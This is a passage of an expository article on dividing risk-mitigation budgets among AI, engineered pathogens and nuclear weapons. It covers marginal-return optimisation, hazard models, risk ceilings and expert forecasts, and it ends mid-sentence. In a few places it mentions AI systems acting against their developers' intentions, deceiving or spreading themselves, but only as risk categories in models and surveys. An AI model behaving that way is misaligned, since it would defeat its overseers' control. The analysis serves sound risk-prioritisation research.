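# Optimal allocation of risk-mitigation effort across multiple technologies over time

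## The allocation problem and its terms

The optimal allocation of risk-mitigation effort is a problem in applied economics and decision theory. Several technologies could each cause a catastrophe, and the problem is how to divide scarce resources for making them safer so that as little danger as possible remains. For example, a foundation or government with 100 million dollars to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons must decide how much to spend on each. It must also decide whether to spend the money now or wait until the dangers are closer and easier to understand.

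Mitigation effort here means money, labour or computing power used to make a catastrophe from a given technology less likely or less severe. Most models assume a planner, an imagined single decision-maker who controls all of this effort. Real funders, ministries and AI companies act separately, and sometimes against one another, but the planner's choice gives a standard to compare theirs with.

### The basic model

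With *n* technologies, the planner chooses the efforts $e_1, \dots, e_n$ that solve

$$\min_{e_1,\dots,e_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i(e_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \le B, \qquad e_i \ge 0.$$

The effort spent on technology *i* is $e_i$, which may be zero but not negative. The response function $R_i$ gives the exposure that remains after a given amount of effort. Exposure is the probability of catastrophe from that technology over a stated period, such as ten years. The weight $w_i$ is the importance the planner gives to a catastrophe from technology *i* relative to the others, usually based on its expected harm. For example, a planner who expects an AI catastrophe to do three times the harm of a nuclear one would give AI three times the weight. The budget $B$ is the total effort available.

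In an invented example, the ten-year exposures with no effort are 4 percent for AI, 2 percent for pathogens and 1 percent for nuclear weapons. Spending 50 million dollars halves the AI exposure, 25 million halves the pathogen exposure and 100 million halves the nuclear exposure. Each further sum of the same size halves what remains. Four ways of dividing 100 million dollars compare as follows, in percentage points.

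| Division | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear | Sum, equal weights | Sum, AI weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to AI | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Half to AI, half to pathogens | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| A third to each | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Everything to pathogens | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 13.1 |

With equal weights, the even three-way split does slightly worse than giving AI everything, and splitting the money between AI and pathogens does better than both. Tripling the weight on AI makes giving AI everything the best of the four divisions. None of the four is optimal, because in the best possible division the last dollar spent in each funded field reduces weighted exposure by the same amount. A real planner would have to estimate the exposures from surveys, forecasts and expert judgment.

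A good deal depends on the shape of the response function. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works with a single risk and an exponential curve. In the notation used here it is

$$R(e) = (1-\varphi)R_0 + \varphi R_0\, e^{-\alpha e},$$

where $R_0$ is the exposure with no effort, $\varphi$ the share of it that effort can remove, and $\alpha$ the effectiveness of spending. Jones's baseline sets $R_0$ at 1 percent and $\varphi$ at one half, and supposes that a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. So one year's GDP brings the exposure from 1 percent down to 0.75, a second brings it to 0.625, and no amount of money gets it below 0.5. Jones chose these values as plausible starting points and varied them widely, since nobody has measured the curve.

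In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt assumes a different form of diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a few orders of magnitude, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it. The chance that one more unit of work solves it is then proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work it will receive before the solution is needed. If two problems are otherwise alike, and one will receive $10 million in total and the other $100 million, an extra million dollars adds ten times as much to the chance of solving the first. Cotton-Barratt warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the conclusions.

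The same structure also appears outside the study of catastrophes. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), an AI developer divides engineering effort among several kinds of harm under a cost budget. The paper's examples of how harm falls with effort include an exponential curve and a straight line. On the straight line, every unit of effort removes the same amount of harm until none is left, so a planner can eliminate a risk entirely, which is impossible on the exponential curve. Each further unit of effort can also cost more than the one before, which is a second source of diminishing returns.

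The basic model also assumes that $R_i$ depends only on $e_i$, so money spent on pathogens does not reduce the risk from AI. Disaster planners already know of cases where this assumption fails. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) selects homeland-security projects under fixed budgets, including 2 million and 20 million dollars, and some of its candidate projects reduce the harm from floods, cyberattacks, earthquakes and dam failures all at once.

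### Hazard and survival

An exposure covers a whole period, so it cannot show whether the danger falls in the first year or the last. Models that follow events through time start from the hazard rate, $\lambda(t)$: the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Added up over the period, the hazard rate gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of survival is *e* raised to minus that number:

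$$H = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt, \qquad \Pr(\text{survival}) = e^{-H}, \qquad R = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) gives an example in which the hazard rate stays at 0.01 a month. Over twelve months the cumulative hazard is 0.12, so the world survives the year with probability $e^{-0.12}$, or about 89 percent, and the exposure, the probability of catastrophe, is about 11 percent. Over ten years at the same rate, the cumulative hazard reaches 1.2, but the probability of catastrophe is only 70 percent, because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if the world has survived the earlier ones.

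The same arithmetic explains why halving the hazard does not halve a large exposure. An exposure of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and halving that hazard lowers the exposure only to 50 percent. When the hazard is small, the two are nearly equal. A cumulative hazard of 0.01, for example, gives an exposure of 0.995 percent. If catastrophes from different technologies are independent, their hazards add exactly, but their probabilities add only approximately, and only when they are small. The basic model sums exposures, so it is more reliable for risks of one or two percent than for the much larger risks that some forecasters assign to AI.

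### State risk and step risk

State risk accumulates for as long as a technology stays at a given level. Each advance to a new level brings step risk, also called transition risk, however long the advance takes. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its example of a state risk is a strike by an asteroid of a certain size, which, without efforts at deflection, is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it can happen. Nuclear arsenals kept ready for use are a technological example. For step risk, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) points to a "Russian roulette" model, in which developing each new technology is an experiment with some chance of disaster. Cancelling the experiment removes that chance, but changing its date does not affect it.

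Both kinds can occur in one technology. A second paper, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the hazard from a leading AI developer as

$$\lambda(t) = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\,\right] e^{-S}.$$

*F* is the capability of the developer's best model. The term $h(F)$ is state risk, which accrues each month because a model in use keeps having opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. The term $k(F)$ is step risk per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. *S* is the safety knowledge accumulated through research, and it scales both risks down.

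Suppose, again with invented figures, that state risk is 0.002 a month and that moving to the next generation of models carries a step risk of 0.03. If the move takes a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.024 + 0.03 = 0.054. If it takes two years, the accumulated state risk doubles to 0.048 and the step risk stays the same, for a total of 0.078. Going slower therefore increases the cumulative hazard, unless the extra year produces enough safety knowledge to offset the increase.

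Dividing AI risk into state risk and step risk is a matter of judgment. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Gan's baseline scenario assumes that half of the hazard is of each kind. The split matters to a planner because a state risk gives some reason to act as soon as possible, while a step risk creates no general presumption for or against delay.

### Budgets and ceilings

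The budget $B$ limits what the planner spends, while a risk ceiling limits the danger the planner accepts. The two are easy to confuse because writers on risk management also use the term "risk budget". *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI systems, uses *B* for the maximum allowable risk, which it divides among a system's data, hardware and models. In this report, that quantity is a risk ceiling.

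A planner can fix the budget and seek the lowest exposure it allows, or fix a ceiling on exposure and seek the lowest cost of meeting it. In the example with three technologies and equal weights, a budget of 100 million dollars can reduce the summed exposure to about 3.4 percentage points at best. Reaching 3 points would take about 119 million.

Regulatory proposals for AI contain rules of both kinds. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, includes an option that regulates effort by requiring companies to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power to serving outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that they publish. These shares are minimums, whereas a budget is a maximum, but both control inputs. Another option is a ceiling that requires each company to incur less than, say, 1 percent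 existential risk a month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan observes that if a rule fixes the use of computing power, the level of risk depends on how productive safety research proves to be, whereas under a ceiling the length of the delay depends on it.

A monthly ceiling may also allow more total risk than it seems to. Three companies each running at a hazard of 1 percent a month for 18 months accumulate a hazard of 0.54, or a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. If development takes 30 months, the chance is 59 percent, even though every company has stayed within the ceiling. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its example figure is high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failure conditions in aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight-hour.

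### Static and dynamic models

In the basic static model, the planner divides a fixed budget once, with exposures and response functions given in advance. In a dynamic model, the planner chooses effort over time, and each choice changes the conditions for later ones.

A programme that permanently halves a hazard of 0.02 a year leaves a cumulative hazard of 0.05 over five years if it is completed at the start, and 0.08 if it is completed after three years at the same price. The two cases are identical in a static model that includes only the price and the halving. They differ in Gan's model, where safety knowledge is a stock, so research done early lowers every later hazard. There may still be good reasons to wait. Toby Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, that people are nearsighted about distant threats,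 so work done closer to the danger is better aimed.

Static models can also make halting development look safer than it is. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that a growing literature studies risky technology in static settings where stagnation is perfectly safe. Once a dangerous technology exists, a world that stops developing new technology still faces state risk every year.

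### Where the models come from

Economists were modelling catastrophes long before anyone applied the method to AI; Maureen Cropper's work on environmental catastrophes dates from 1976. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) considered how to choose among several at once, including nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, pandemics and climate change. Their planner has no fixed budget and decides which catastrophes are worth the permanent loss of consumption that averting them requires. Around the same time, researchers concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, began to write about priorities in similar terms. Ord's 2014 essay considered when to do which kind of work. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt gave a formula for comparing any two risks, in which the value of a little more work on a risk is the probability of having to face it multiplied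 by the chance that the extra work solves it. The newest models, from 2026, concern computing power inside AI companies. Gan divides it among capability research, safety research and paying customers, and minimises cumulative hazard subject to a cap on the services customers lose and a limit on delay. Gan's main risk figures come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan presents the results as consequences of those judgments rather than as estimates.

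## Measuring technology-specific exposure and choosing the weights

To minimise the weighted sum, a planner needs an exposure and a weight for each technology. Published probabilities of catastrophe are easy to find, but most are defined slightly differently, and a planner who puts them into one sum without adjustment can misallocate money.

### What an exposure estimate must specify

A usable estimate states the event, the period, the mitigation it already assumes, and whether the world must first have survived the other risks.

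A technology's estimated risk can vary enormously with the event chosen to measure it. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the same panel gave a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

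The event that a probability refers to can also change when others repeat the estimate. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, citing the same news report, describes the 25 percent as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

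The definition must also specify which technology each catastrophe is attributed to. For example, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health includes the use of AI to create bioweapons in its category of malicious AI (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). A planner who uses this category and adds a separate estimate for engineered pathogens may count the same pandemic twice.

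Differences in time period are easier to correct, because any exposure can be converted into an average hazard rate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Anderson calls this over three times the 3 percent that AI specialists gave in 2022 for AI-driven extinction by 2100. But Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while theirs covers 78. At a constant rate, his implies a hazard of at least 1.05 percent a year and theirs about 0.04 percent, a roughly 27-fold difference.

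Assumed mitigation is harder to see. Most forecasts include the safety work the forecaster expects, so they estimate $R_i(\bar e_i)$, the exposure given that expected effort $\bar e_i$, rather than $R_i(0)$, the exposure with no effort. In the earlier example, AI exposure was 4 percent with no effort, and 50 million dollars halved it. A forecaster who expected that spending would report 2 percent. A planner who took 2 percent as the exposure with no effort would underrate the work already reducing the risk.

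A single word in a survey question may distort risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a survey of AI researchers, whose median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent, with its own survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, whose median was around 50 percent. The audience's question included the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine AI development without safeguards. But the audience had also chosen to attend the event, and the surveys were more than two years apart, so we don't know how much of the gap the word explains.

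For biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* deliberately varies the mitigation that its forecasters assume. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 if AI enabled 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to synthesise influenza. In both cases, they expected the risk to fall back close to its baseline if two safeguards were used together, one of which was screening customers and orders for suspicious requests.

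Finally, one catastrophe can pre-empt another. Suppose the AI exposure over some period is 50 percent, and the nuclear exposure would be 10 percent if AI posed no danger. If the two risks are independent and their hazard rates are constant, the chance that a nuclear catastrophe happens first is 7.3 percent. A report could give either 10 or 7.3 percent as "the nuclear risk". If the AI exposure were 2 percent, the lower figure would be 9.9 percent and the distinction would hardly matter.

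### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

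For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or rights. The experts did this for two scenarios: business as usual, in which organisations and governments add no AI-specific mitigation to their existing practices, and pragmatic mitigations, in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

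| Risk | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Fall as share of starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | about 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive, design weapons or spread themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems.

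Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics fell furthest in percentage points, by about 10 each. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that money works best there, because their design cannot distinguish between three explanations: the experts may find these risks more tractable, mitigation may already be under way, or large risks may have more room to fall. The last explanation could hold even if all the risks were equally tractable. If every mitigation halved its risk, a 20 percent risk would lose 10 points and a 10 percent risk only 5.

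Measuring the fall as a share removes some of that effect and ranks competitive dynamics clearly first. It still does not give a marginal return, because the mitigation scenario does not specify how much is spent. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring the experts on a spending figure, and different experts may have imagined different policies. The study therefore provides two points on a response function for each risk, but not the difference in effort between them.

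The probabilities also cannot be meaningfully added up. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent, but the study did not assess any joint probability. According to an MIT Sloan article, the researchers warn that the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

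These figures are also not comparable with estimates of mass death, because a $100 billion loss is a far easier threshold to reach than the roughly 800 million deaths used in some forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues point out that those tournaments put the probability for AI at 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. They add that their own panel consists of risk specialists with no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

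### AI beside biological and nuclear risk

Figures compared across technologies should all refer to the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute's recent work comes closest to this, using a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity (more than a tenth in the question for its human panel). Its September 2026 figures are the median forecasts of four AI models, which it publishes on an automated dashboard.

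| Forecast | AI, by 2050 | Any cause, by 2050 | AI, by 2100 | Any cause, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 2% | 4.2% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 6% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 19% |

If AI risk is independent of the other causes, the table implies that those causes together have an exposure by 2100 of about 5.3 percent for the experts and 7.6 percent for the AI models. This gap is small compared with their disagreement over AI. The expert figures also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert puts an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. AI's share of the total risk is about 30 percent in the slow case and 67 percent in the rapid one. Some forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to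 catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, which again raises the problem of double counting.

Neither row splits the remainder into pathogens, nuclear weapons and other causes. That split has to come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute held in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe of the same size by 2100 at 4 percent for nuclear weapons, 2.1 percent for AI and 0.8 percent for engineered pathogens. These forecasts are now four years old and predate ChatGPT, but the tournament's results are still used. Anderson traces the Lancet Commission's probabilities of AI-driven extinction, 0.4 percent from superforecasters and 3 percent from AI specialists, to this tournament.

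### What the weights stand for

A weight measures expected harm, so it has to match the event's definition. For example, a higher death threshold lowers the exposure and raises the weight. Only the ratios between weights affect how a budget is divided, so multiplying every weight by ten leaves the division unchanged.

What counts as harm is a moral choice. A planner may count deaths, the permanent loss of humanity's future, or lost consumption, as Martin and Pindyck do when they ask which catastrophes are worth paying to avert. Counting deaths makes a disaster that kills a billion people a thousand times as bad as one that kills a million. If the planner counts only the permanent loss of humanity's future, both disasters may count for little if civilisation recovers.

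The following invented figures keep the exposures of the earlier example.

| Technology | Exposure | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Chance the loss is permanent | Chance of permanent loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4% | 100 million | 4 million | 10% | 0.4% |
| Pathogens | 2% | 300 million | 6 million | 2% | 0.04% |
| Nuclear weapons | 1% | 1 billion | 10 million | 0.5% | 0.005% |

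By expected deaths, nuclear weapons come first and AI last. By permanent loss the order reverses completely, although every exposure is the same.

Data from the Lancet Commission show how much this choice matters. The Commission measures harm in disability-adjusted life-years, or years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. Dockrill reports that obesity has the largest avoidable burden among 15 major threats, at 23.1 billion such years by 2100. The Commission puts malicious AI and nuclear war in a separate class because they could cause extinction. Suppose extinction took 40 healthy years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion years in all. The expected loss from AI would be 9.6 billion years at the specialists' 3 percent and 1.3 billion at the superforecasters' 0.4 percent, both well below obesity's. AI's expected loss exceeds obesity's only if the planner also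 counts people who would never be born. The planner would have to value the whole loss at more than about 2.4 times the years lost by those now alive under the specialists' figure, or about 18 times under the superforecasters'.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) finds the same dependence in a model of whether faster science is desirable, given that it may bring engineered pandemics sooner. Clancy estimates that the forecasts of the tournament's experts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times that implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. In one version of the model, faster science is undesirable under the experts' forecasts if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of current social welfare, and the threshold is vastly higher under the superforecasters' forecasts.

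### Adding risks or multiplying the chances of survival

A planner who cares only about survival has a different objective from the weighted sum. If the risks are independent, the probability of surviving all of them is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the exposure to technology *i*. With exposures of 4, 2 and 1 percent, the sum is 7 percent and the true chance of at least one catastrophe is 6.86 percent. For exposures of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the sum is 100 percent, yet the world survives with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28 percent.

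Eliminating risk *i* raises survival by

$$p_i \prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j).$$

The product in this expression is the chance of surviving all the other risks. If those are 50 and 30 percent, eliminating a 20 percent risk raises the overall chance of survival by only 7 percentage points, because the world would often have perished from the others anyway. If the others are 5 percent each, the gain is 18 points. With an unweighted sum, the gain would be 20 points in both cases.

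Reducing the largest risk also raises the product most when the available reductions are equal in size. Taking 10 percentage points off the 50 percent risk raises survival from 28 to 33.6 percent, while taking 10 points off the 20 percent risk raises it only to 31.5 percent.

The correct objective depends on what the weights measure. Extinction can happen only once, so a planner who weighs only extinction should use the product. If the planner instead counts deaths, several catastrophes can each add to the toll, and expected deaths equal the weighted sum exactly. This holds even for large or correlated risks, as long as one catastrophe does not change how many people another kills.

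### Whether the numbers are too soft to use

One could reasonably refuse to optimise over these estimates. The EA Forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* complains that some aggregate forecasts differ by more than a factor of ten. It also points to a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment from loss of control of AI than to the same outcome from AI advances of any kind. These probabilities are inconsistent, because the second event includes the first.

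Track records do not yet show who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. We don't yet know whether such accuracy carries over to longer horizons, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* points to the questions that resolve by 2030 for evidence. AI forecasters also disagree. According to the institute, a model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026, but the four models on its dashboard give probabilities ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2050.

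The usual reply is that a funder has to divide the money somehow, and any division implies weights. Under the even split of 100 million dollars in the earlier example, the last dollar spent on AI removes 6.3 times as much exposure as the last dollar spent on nuclear weapons. At the optimum, the last dollar spent on each technology must be equally valuable, so the even split is optimal only for a planner who considers a nuclear catastrophe 6.3 times as bad as an AI one.

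This reply is weaker than it may seem. If the AI exposure with no effort were 0.5 percent instead of 4 percent, the same split would imply a nuclear weight of only 0.8. A budget alone does not reveal anyone's weights, because it also reflects beliefs about exposure and about how effective spending is. A funder who cannot avoid making a judgment might still do better with a rule of thumb than with a bad calculation.

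A sensitivity calculation can test that. Suppose the AI exposure is either 4 or 0.5 percent, an eightfold gap close to the one between the tournament specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction risk. All other figures stay as before, with equal weights. The last two columns give the total remaining exposure in percentage points.

| Division (AI / pathogens / nuclear, $ million) | If AI exposure is 4% | If AI exposure is 0.5% |
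|---|---|---|
| Best for 4%: 67 / 33 / 0 | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Best for 0.5%: 7 / 79 / 14 | 4.76 | 1.59 |
| Best for the average, 2.25%: 53 / 47 / 0 | 3.46 | 1.78 |
| Even split: 33 / 33 / 33 | 4.11 | 1.90 |

A planner who trusts the wrong side does worse than the even split, whichever side that is, so the objection is a valid warning against false confidence. But a planner who gives each side equal credence and optimises for the average does better than the even split whichever side is right. This planner needs only the average because the sum is proportional to each exposure, though a planner who could wait and learn more would have other options.

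Rough estimates can also be enough to answer a question if they are far from the threshold at which the answer changes. Clancy calculates that, leaving aside the end of civilisation, the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers unless the dangers add more than about 0.15 percentage points to annual mortality. Both groups' forecasts are well below that threshold, so their 20-fold disagreement over mortality does not change the conclusion.

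The result of the budget example is less robust when the uncertainty is about what money can achieve. Suppose 25 million dollars, rather than 100 million, is enough to halve the nuclear risk, but the planner does not know this. If the AI exposure is 4 percent, the division based on the average still does better than the even split (3.46 versus 3.71, where lower is better). If the AI exposure is 0.5 percent, the even split does better (1.51 versus 1.78), because it puts money into reducing nuclear risk and the division based on the average puts in none.

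## Equal marginal returns, the solution of the static model

When AI exposure was 4 percent, the best way to spend 100 million dollars was 67 million on AI, 33 million on pathogens and nothing on nuclear weapons. This split follows the rule that the last dollar spent on each funded technology has the same effect. If the effects differed, the planner could lower the weighted sum by moving a dollar to where it does more.

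### Deriving the rule

The marginal return on technology *i* is $-w_iR_i'(e_i)$, the fall in weighted exposure bought by one more unit of effort. The minus sign makes it positive, because exposure falls as effort rises. To find the best division, the planner puts a price $\mu$ on each unit of effort and minimises the Lagrangian

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i(e_i) + \mu\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i - B\right).$$

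Once effort has a price, the planner can treat each technology separately, adding effort as long as another unit removes more weighted exposure than it costs. This gives two conditions:

$$-w_iR_i'(e_i) = \mu \ \text{ if } e_i > 0, \qquad -w_iR_i'(0) \le \mu \ \text{ if } e_i = 0.$$

Every technology that receives effort has the same marginal return, $\mu$. A technology whose first unit of effort returns less than $\mu$ receives none, which is a corner solution. If $\mu$ is too high, part of the budget $B$ goes unused, so the planner lowers $\mu$ until the efforts add up to $B$.

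The price at which this happens is the Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, also called the shadow price of the budget. One more unit of budget would reduce weighted exposure by about $\mu$, whichever funded technology received it.

If effort becomes more expensive as more of it goes to one technology, the planner compares the exposure removed per extra dollar instead of per extra unit of effort. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, each kind of harm has its own rising cost curve $c_i$, so the planner equalises $-w_iR_i'(e_i)/c_i'(e_i)$ across harms.

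A division that satisfies both conditions is guaranteed to be optimal only when returns diminish in every technology. When returns increase, such a division can be the worst one available.

### The rule applied to three technologies

Suppose that, with no effort, the exposure is 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pathogens and 1 percent for nuclear weapons. These figures are invented. The weights are equal, the budget is 20 units, and the response function is

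$$R_i(e_i) = r_i\,e^{-0.1e_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the exposure with no effort. Each unit removes about 9.5 percent of whatever exposure remains, and the marginal return is always a tenth of the remaining exposure.

At the start, the marginal return is 1.0 percentage point per unit for AI, 0.3 for pathogens and 0.1 for nuclear weapons. The planner therefore spends only on AI until AI exposure has fallen to 3 percent, which takes $10\ln(10/3)$, or 12.0 units. The marginal returns for AI and pathogens are then equal, and the planner splits the remaining 8.0 units equally between them. AI ends with 16.0 units and pathogens with 4.0, and each has an exposure of 2.0 percent. The shadow price is then 0.2 percentage points per unit. Nuclear weapons receive nothing because the first unit spent on them would return only 0.1.

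| Division | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear | Total exposure left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.0% |
| Equal split | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.2% |
| Everything on the largest risk | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5.4% |
| Proportional to risk | 14.3 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 5.2% |
| Optimum | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 5.0% |

The equal split is by far the worst of these four ways to spend the full budget. Small errors near the optimum lower the total very little, because the marginal returns there are almost equal. Moving one unit from AI to pathogens raises the total by only 0.02 points.

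The planner starts allocating effort to reducing nuclear risk when the budget passes 34.0 units. By then the planner has reduced both AI and pathogen exposure to 1 percent, and the shadow price has fallen to 0.1. A planner with 20 units can therefore allocate none to nuclear risk even if they think the risk is important and work on it would help.

If work on technology *i* has its own effectiveness $\alpha_i$ in place of 0.1, the effort on each funded technology is

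$$e_i = \frac{1}{\alpha_i}\ln\!\left(\frac{\alpha_i w_i r_i}{\mu}\right).$$

The best allocation to a technology can fall when work on it becomes more effective. If AI safety work were twice as effective, with $\alpha = 0.2$, the best division would give AI 13.0 units and pathogens 7.0, because the AI work would bring exposure down to low levels sooner. If it were half as effective, AI would receive 16.7 units, hardly more than at its original effectiveness, because each unit would achieve less but there would be more exposure left to remove.

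### Other response functions

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort removes the same number of percentage points. Over the range where this holds, $R_i = A_i - b_i\ln e_i$, where $A_i$ and $b_i$ are constants. The marginal return is $w_ib_i/e_i$, and setting it equal to $\mu$ gives

$$e_i = B\,\frac{w_ib_i}{\sum_j w_jb_j}.$$

If a doubling removes the same number of points from every exposure, effort is proportional to weight. A technology with three times the weight receives three times the effort, whereas in the exponential case tripling a weight only adds a fixed amount to the effort for a given $\mu$. If a doubling instead removes the same share of each starting exposure, effort is proportional to weight times exposure. With 20 units and equal weights, this gives the proportional split in the table above.

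This formula gives every technology some effort, because the marginal return at zero effort is infinite. That is unrealistic, and one remedy is to count work that others have already done. If $k_i$ units are already in place and benefits grow with $\ln(k_i+e_i)$, equally for every technology, the planner should raise the total $k_i+e_i$ to a common level wherever it is lower. With 2, 8 and 15 units in place and 10 to add, the common level is 10, so the technologies receive 8, 2 and 0 units. Narasimhan uses the same mathematics in *Water Filling in Communications* to divide a fixed amount of power among channels and maximise their total transmission rate. The name "water filling" comes from imagining water poured over an uneven floor.

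The next table keeps the exposures at 10, 3 and 1 percent and changes only how the share of each exposure that is removed grows with effort.

| Share of starting exposure removed | Best division (AI / pathogens / nuclear) |
|---|---|
| Exponential, as above | 16.0 / 4.0 / 0 |
| Rises with the logarithm of effort | 14.3 / 4.3 / 1.4 |
| Rises with the square root of effort | 18.2 / 1.6 / 0.2 |
| Rises in a straight line, complete at 20 units | 20 / 0 / 0 |
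| Nothing below 8 units, everything at 8 | 8 / 8 / 0, with 4 left over |

In the last row, the equal split gives each technology 6.7 units, which is too little to solve anything, so all 14 points of exposure remain. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, construct a general case with *n* problems that each need one full unit and a budget slightly smaller than *n*. For example, with ten problems and 9.5 units, an equal split solves none, while funding nine in full leaves one unsolved.

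Increasing returns cause similar trouble even without a sharp threshold. Take two risks of 5 percent each, a budget of 10 units of effort, and the response function $R(e) = 5\,(1-e^2/100)$, under which each unit reduces risk more than the one before. An even split leaves a total of 7.5 percent, while putting everything on either risk leaves 5 percent. The even split satisfies the Lagrange conditions, because both marginal returns are 0.5, but it is the worst way to divide the 10 units. A campaign for a treaty might have returns like this if it achieves almost nothing until it has nearly enough support.

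### Why unknown difficulty suggests logarithmic returns

Nobody has measured the response function for preventing an AI catastrophe, so the choice of curve needs another justification. In an essay written before the 2015 paper on timing, Cotton-Barratt derives a curve from our ignorance of that function.

The argument assumes that a problem has a difficulty *D*. Spending less than *D* achieves nothing, and spending *D* solves the problem completely. So the true response function is a threshold, but the planner does not know where it lies. Cotton-Barratt considers problems so poorly understood that no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30 percent chance of containing *D*. A planner this uncertain should have beliefs that are broad and fairly smooth on a logarithmic scale, and Cotton-Barratt approximates them as flat between a lowest plausible difficulty *x* and a highest one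 *y*. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches *z* is then

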